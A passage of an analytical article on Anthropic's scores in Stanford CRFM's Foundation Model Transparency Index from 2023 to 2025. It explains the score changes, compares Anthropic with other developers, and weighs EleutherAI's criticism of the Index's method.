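The point for training stages probably doesn't reflect a change in openness, since Anthropic used the same main techniques for both models. CRFM's scorers were apparently stricter about the order of the stages the second time, or had less to read. The point for evaluating mitigations could be similar, because it depends on how directly a test has to measure a safeguard's effect.

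### Why the score rose

Anthropic had published more by 2024. For the first edition, Stanford CRFM (2023) counted only what was public by 15 September 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy after that date, and in March 2024 it published the Claude 3 model card, which included the results of tests done under the policy. Most of the new risk points are based on that card, as are the points for data curation, hardware owner and core frameworks.

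The method had changed too. Anthropic could now make its own case to CRFM, and it had several weeks instead of two to contest the scores. Some gains could come from either the new method or changes Anthropic made. In 2023, for example, CRFM's researchers found no notice that users were dealing with an AI except the words "Message Claude". Anthropic may have since added a clearer notice, or it may have shown CRFM one that the researchers had missed.

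CRFM scored the same model both times for three other companies, which helps separate the two causes. OpenAI's score for GPT-4 rose by one point, and Meta's score for Llama 2 rose by four points across the 13 main subdomains. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, but about half of its final score came from new information it published through the process. So the new method didn't raise scores much for companies that had little to add. The sample is small, but it suggests that Anthropic's gain came mostly from what it published about Claude 3.

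Anthropic disclosed little new information through the Index process. Its report marks four answers as new disclosures, on its instructions to data workers, the products that use Claude 3, the reasons it gives for bans, and appeals. Without those four points, it would have scored 47. But Anthropic already had the points for instructions and products in 2023, so new disclosures account for only two of the 19 gains.

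The average company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score. Without new disclosures, the average would have been about 44, below Anthropic's 47. This comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's relative standing, because CRFM did not mark most of the answers that rely on the Claude 3 model card as new, although the card also came out during the process. CRFM seems to have reserved the mark mainly for information that companies published because of the Index. By contrast, it cites AI21 Labs' first model card for Jurassic-2 as an example of new information.

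### Anthropic compared with other companies

Anthropic's score rose, but the average rose more. Anthropic went from sixth of ten in 2023, one point below the average of 37, to tenth of 14 in 2024, seven points below the average of 58. It overtook OpenAI and Google, but AI21 Labs moved ahead of it and five companies new to the Index scored higher. The eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average, compared with Anthropic's 15.

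The gap comes entirely from the upstream domain, where Anthropic scored about 2.5 points below the average on each of data, data labor and compute.

On labor, the comparison is a little unfair. Several companies scored well because they disclosed that they used no outside data workers, which is easy to disclose. The other 11 companies averaged about 2.5 of 7 points, about 1.5 more than Anthropic's single point.

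Companies' scores differed far more on the upstream indicators than in any other area. BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which together developed the coding model StarCoder, earned all 32 upstream points and the highest total, 85. The startup Adept earned one upstream point and the lowest total, 33. StarCoder's developers also released its weights, and companies that do this tend to be more open about how they built their models.

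Anthropic's score of 51 looks better when compared with those of its closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, which also kept their models' weights private. OpenAI scored 49, and Google scored lower than that. The three companies are best seen as roughly level.

### Why companies withhold information

Companies gave CRFM several reasons for leaving indicators unanswered. Some had the information but feared lawsuits over their data or wanted to protect trade secrets. Others had never collected it and would have found it costly to produce. In large companies, lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives might all have to agree before the company released anything. Sometimes another company held the information, such as a cloud provider that knew how much energy its machines had used. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers often seemed to have misunderstood the question.

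CRFM does not attribute these reasons to particular companies, but several plausibly apply to Anthropic. Amazon and Google may not have given it exact energy figures, and legal risk is an obvious reason to withhold information about copyrighted data.

Anthropic could have given its reasons for not disclosing information, as a few companies did. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, said in its report that it could not give outsiders its training data because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use. Readers can assess that explanation, but they cannot tell from "Not disclosed" whether Anthropic was unable or unwilling to answer.

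Customers may have more influence on transparency than researchers do. Some developers told CRFM that they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. Others said they already shared more with customers than they could make public. The Index gives no credit for information that a company shares only with customers or governments.

### How generous the scores are

CRFM says its bar for many indicators was low. When an answer seemed to deserve about half a point, its scorers usually rounded up, and they gave companies the benefit of the doubt in gray areas. Anthropic's one line on data curation benefited from this leniency. A stricter scorer could easily have given Anthropic a total in the 40s, but would have marked other companies down too.

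Each company also chose which of its models CRFM would score. CRFM asked for the flagship, judged by resources spent, capabilities and effect on society, but could not check that the company had chosen it. A company could raise its score by choosing a model it had little reason to keep secret. Microsoft chose Phi-2 and Mistral chose Mistral 7B, both small models with openly available weights. Anthropic chose its newest and most capable family, the one it had the most to lose by disclosing details about. Its low rank is somewhat less damning as a result, since several of the companies above it had less to lose by being open.

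Every indicator counts for one point, so a subdomain with ten indicators counts five times as much as one with two. This weighting hardly affects Anthropic's score, which would be about 55 instead of 51 if each of the 23 subdomains had equal weight. The choice of topics matters far more. For a reader who cares only about how Anthropic built Claude 3, the relevant figure is the upstream score of 22%.

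### Does the Index measure transparency?

The sharpest criticism of the Index came in October 2023 from EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models. Nathan Lambert, Stella Biderman and two co-authors argued that the Index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They had worked on BLOOMZ, one of the models in the first edition, or belonged to institutions that had, so they had an interest in how it was scored. CRFM had given BLOOMZ 53 points, but they thought it deserved 85.

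Many of the questions make sense only for a company that runs a service, such as whether it explains bans, hears appeals, or tells users they are talking to an AI. They don't fit a research group that just puts a model online for anyone to download. EleutherAI considers releasing the weights and giving access to the training data the core of transparency, but together these are worth three points. GPT-4 earned half the points for methods and model basics, even though EleutherAI believed OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it made the model.

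CRFM's researchers answered part of this in correspondence that EleutherAI quotes. They pointed out that developers who release weights can score on six indicators, including access, versioning and change logs. EleutherAI replied that GPT-4 had earned five of the six without releasing any weights.

Anthropic's results fit the criticism quite well. It scored 51 without any of the three points for weights and data access, and seven of its 19 gains were in the downstream domain, which is mostly about products and policies. But Claude 3 is a commercial product, and people who use or buy it have good reason to want this information. The bias EleutherAI describes is a serious problem when comparing Anthropic with a research project, but a much smaller one when comparing it with OpenAI or Google.

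EleutherAI also objects to giving points for writing about risks. It argues that a gun company that hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries is no more transparent than one that doesn't. This is a fair objection to the indicator for describing risks, which Anthropic had already met in 2023. It is weaker against most of the points Anthropic gained in 2024, which were for tests of the actual model. For example, Anthropic reported the share of dangerous cybersecurity tasks that Opus could complete, which outsiders would otherwise have had to work out for themselves.

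A related complaint is that some indicators are levels of a single question, such as whether a company tested for unintended harm and whether outsiders can repeat the test. Anthropic earned both points with the same kind of evidence, so its four-point gain on risks reflects fewer than four separate improvements.

EleutherAI's most worrying prediction was that the Index would become a "pay-to-win game", in which companies with enough staff write a document for every item on the checklist. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, also from CRFM, gives this some support. It finds that companies that prepared their own reports and worked more closely with CRFM scored considerably higher, and concludes that scores depend heavily on effort. But effort also produced useful facts in 2024, since vague prose can't satisfy some indicators. Writer, a US startup, disclosed that it had trained its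 model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, and gave figures for energy and emissions.

The Index is therefore best read as a measure of how completely a company publicly answers a fixed set of questions. Anthropic's rise from 36 to 51 is good evidence that it documented Claude 3 more fully than Claude 2, but it is a weak basis for comparing Anthropic's overall openness with that of a company in a different kind of business.

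### The December 2025 edition

Anthropic scored 46 in December 2025, five points lower than in May 2024. It did not submit a report this time, and Stanford CRFM gathered the information itself, as it had in 2023. CRFM did the same for five other companies. AI agents helped with the search, and the researchers checked everything the agents found. The sources for Anthropic included the system card for Claude 4, a newer model family.

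CRFM rewrote the indicators for 2025, so the fall is not evidence that Anthropic became less open. The 2024 index had 12 indicators on risks, limitations and trustworthiness, and Anthropic met nine of them. In 2025 CRFM merged these subdomains into one with five indicators. It also combined several easy questions about basic properties of the model and added harder ones, including what the model cost to build, how much water its training used, and how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate it. No company adequately answered the question about overlap.

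Comparing Anthropic with companies that faced the same new questions is more informative. The average fell from 58 to 41, partly because several companies new to the Index scored very low. Amazon lost 2 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Anthropic came fourth of 13, behind IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, and went from seven points below the average to five above it. Anthropic met all but two of the indicators that OpenAI met, and others that OpenAI did not. The two it missed were a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws in the model and a policy on how long the company keeps users' data.

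Anthropic also had the highest score of the six companies whose documents CRFM had to search for itself. It could probably have scored higher by submitting a report, since it could have pointed to documents that the search missed or disclosed something new. It still took some part in the process by answering some of CRFM's questions. IBM's score of 95, the highest total in any of the three editions, shows how much a determined company could achieve. IBM also met six indicators that no other company did.
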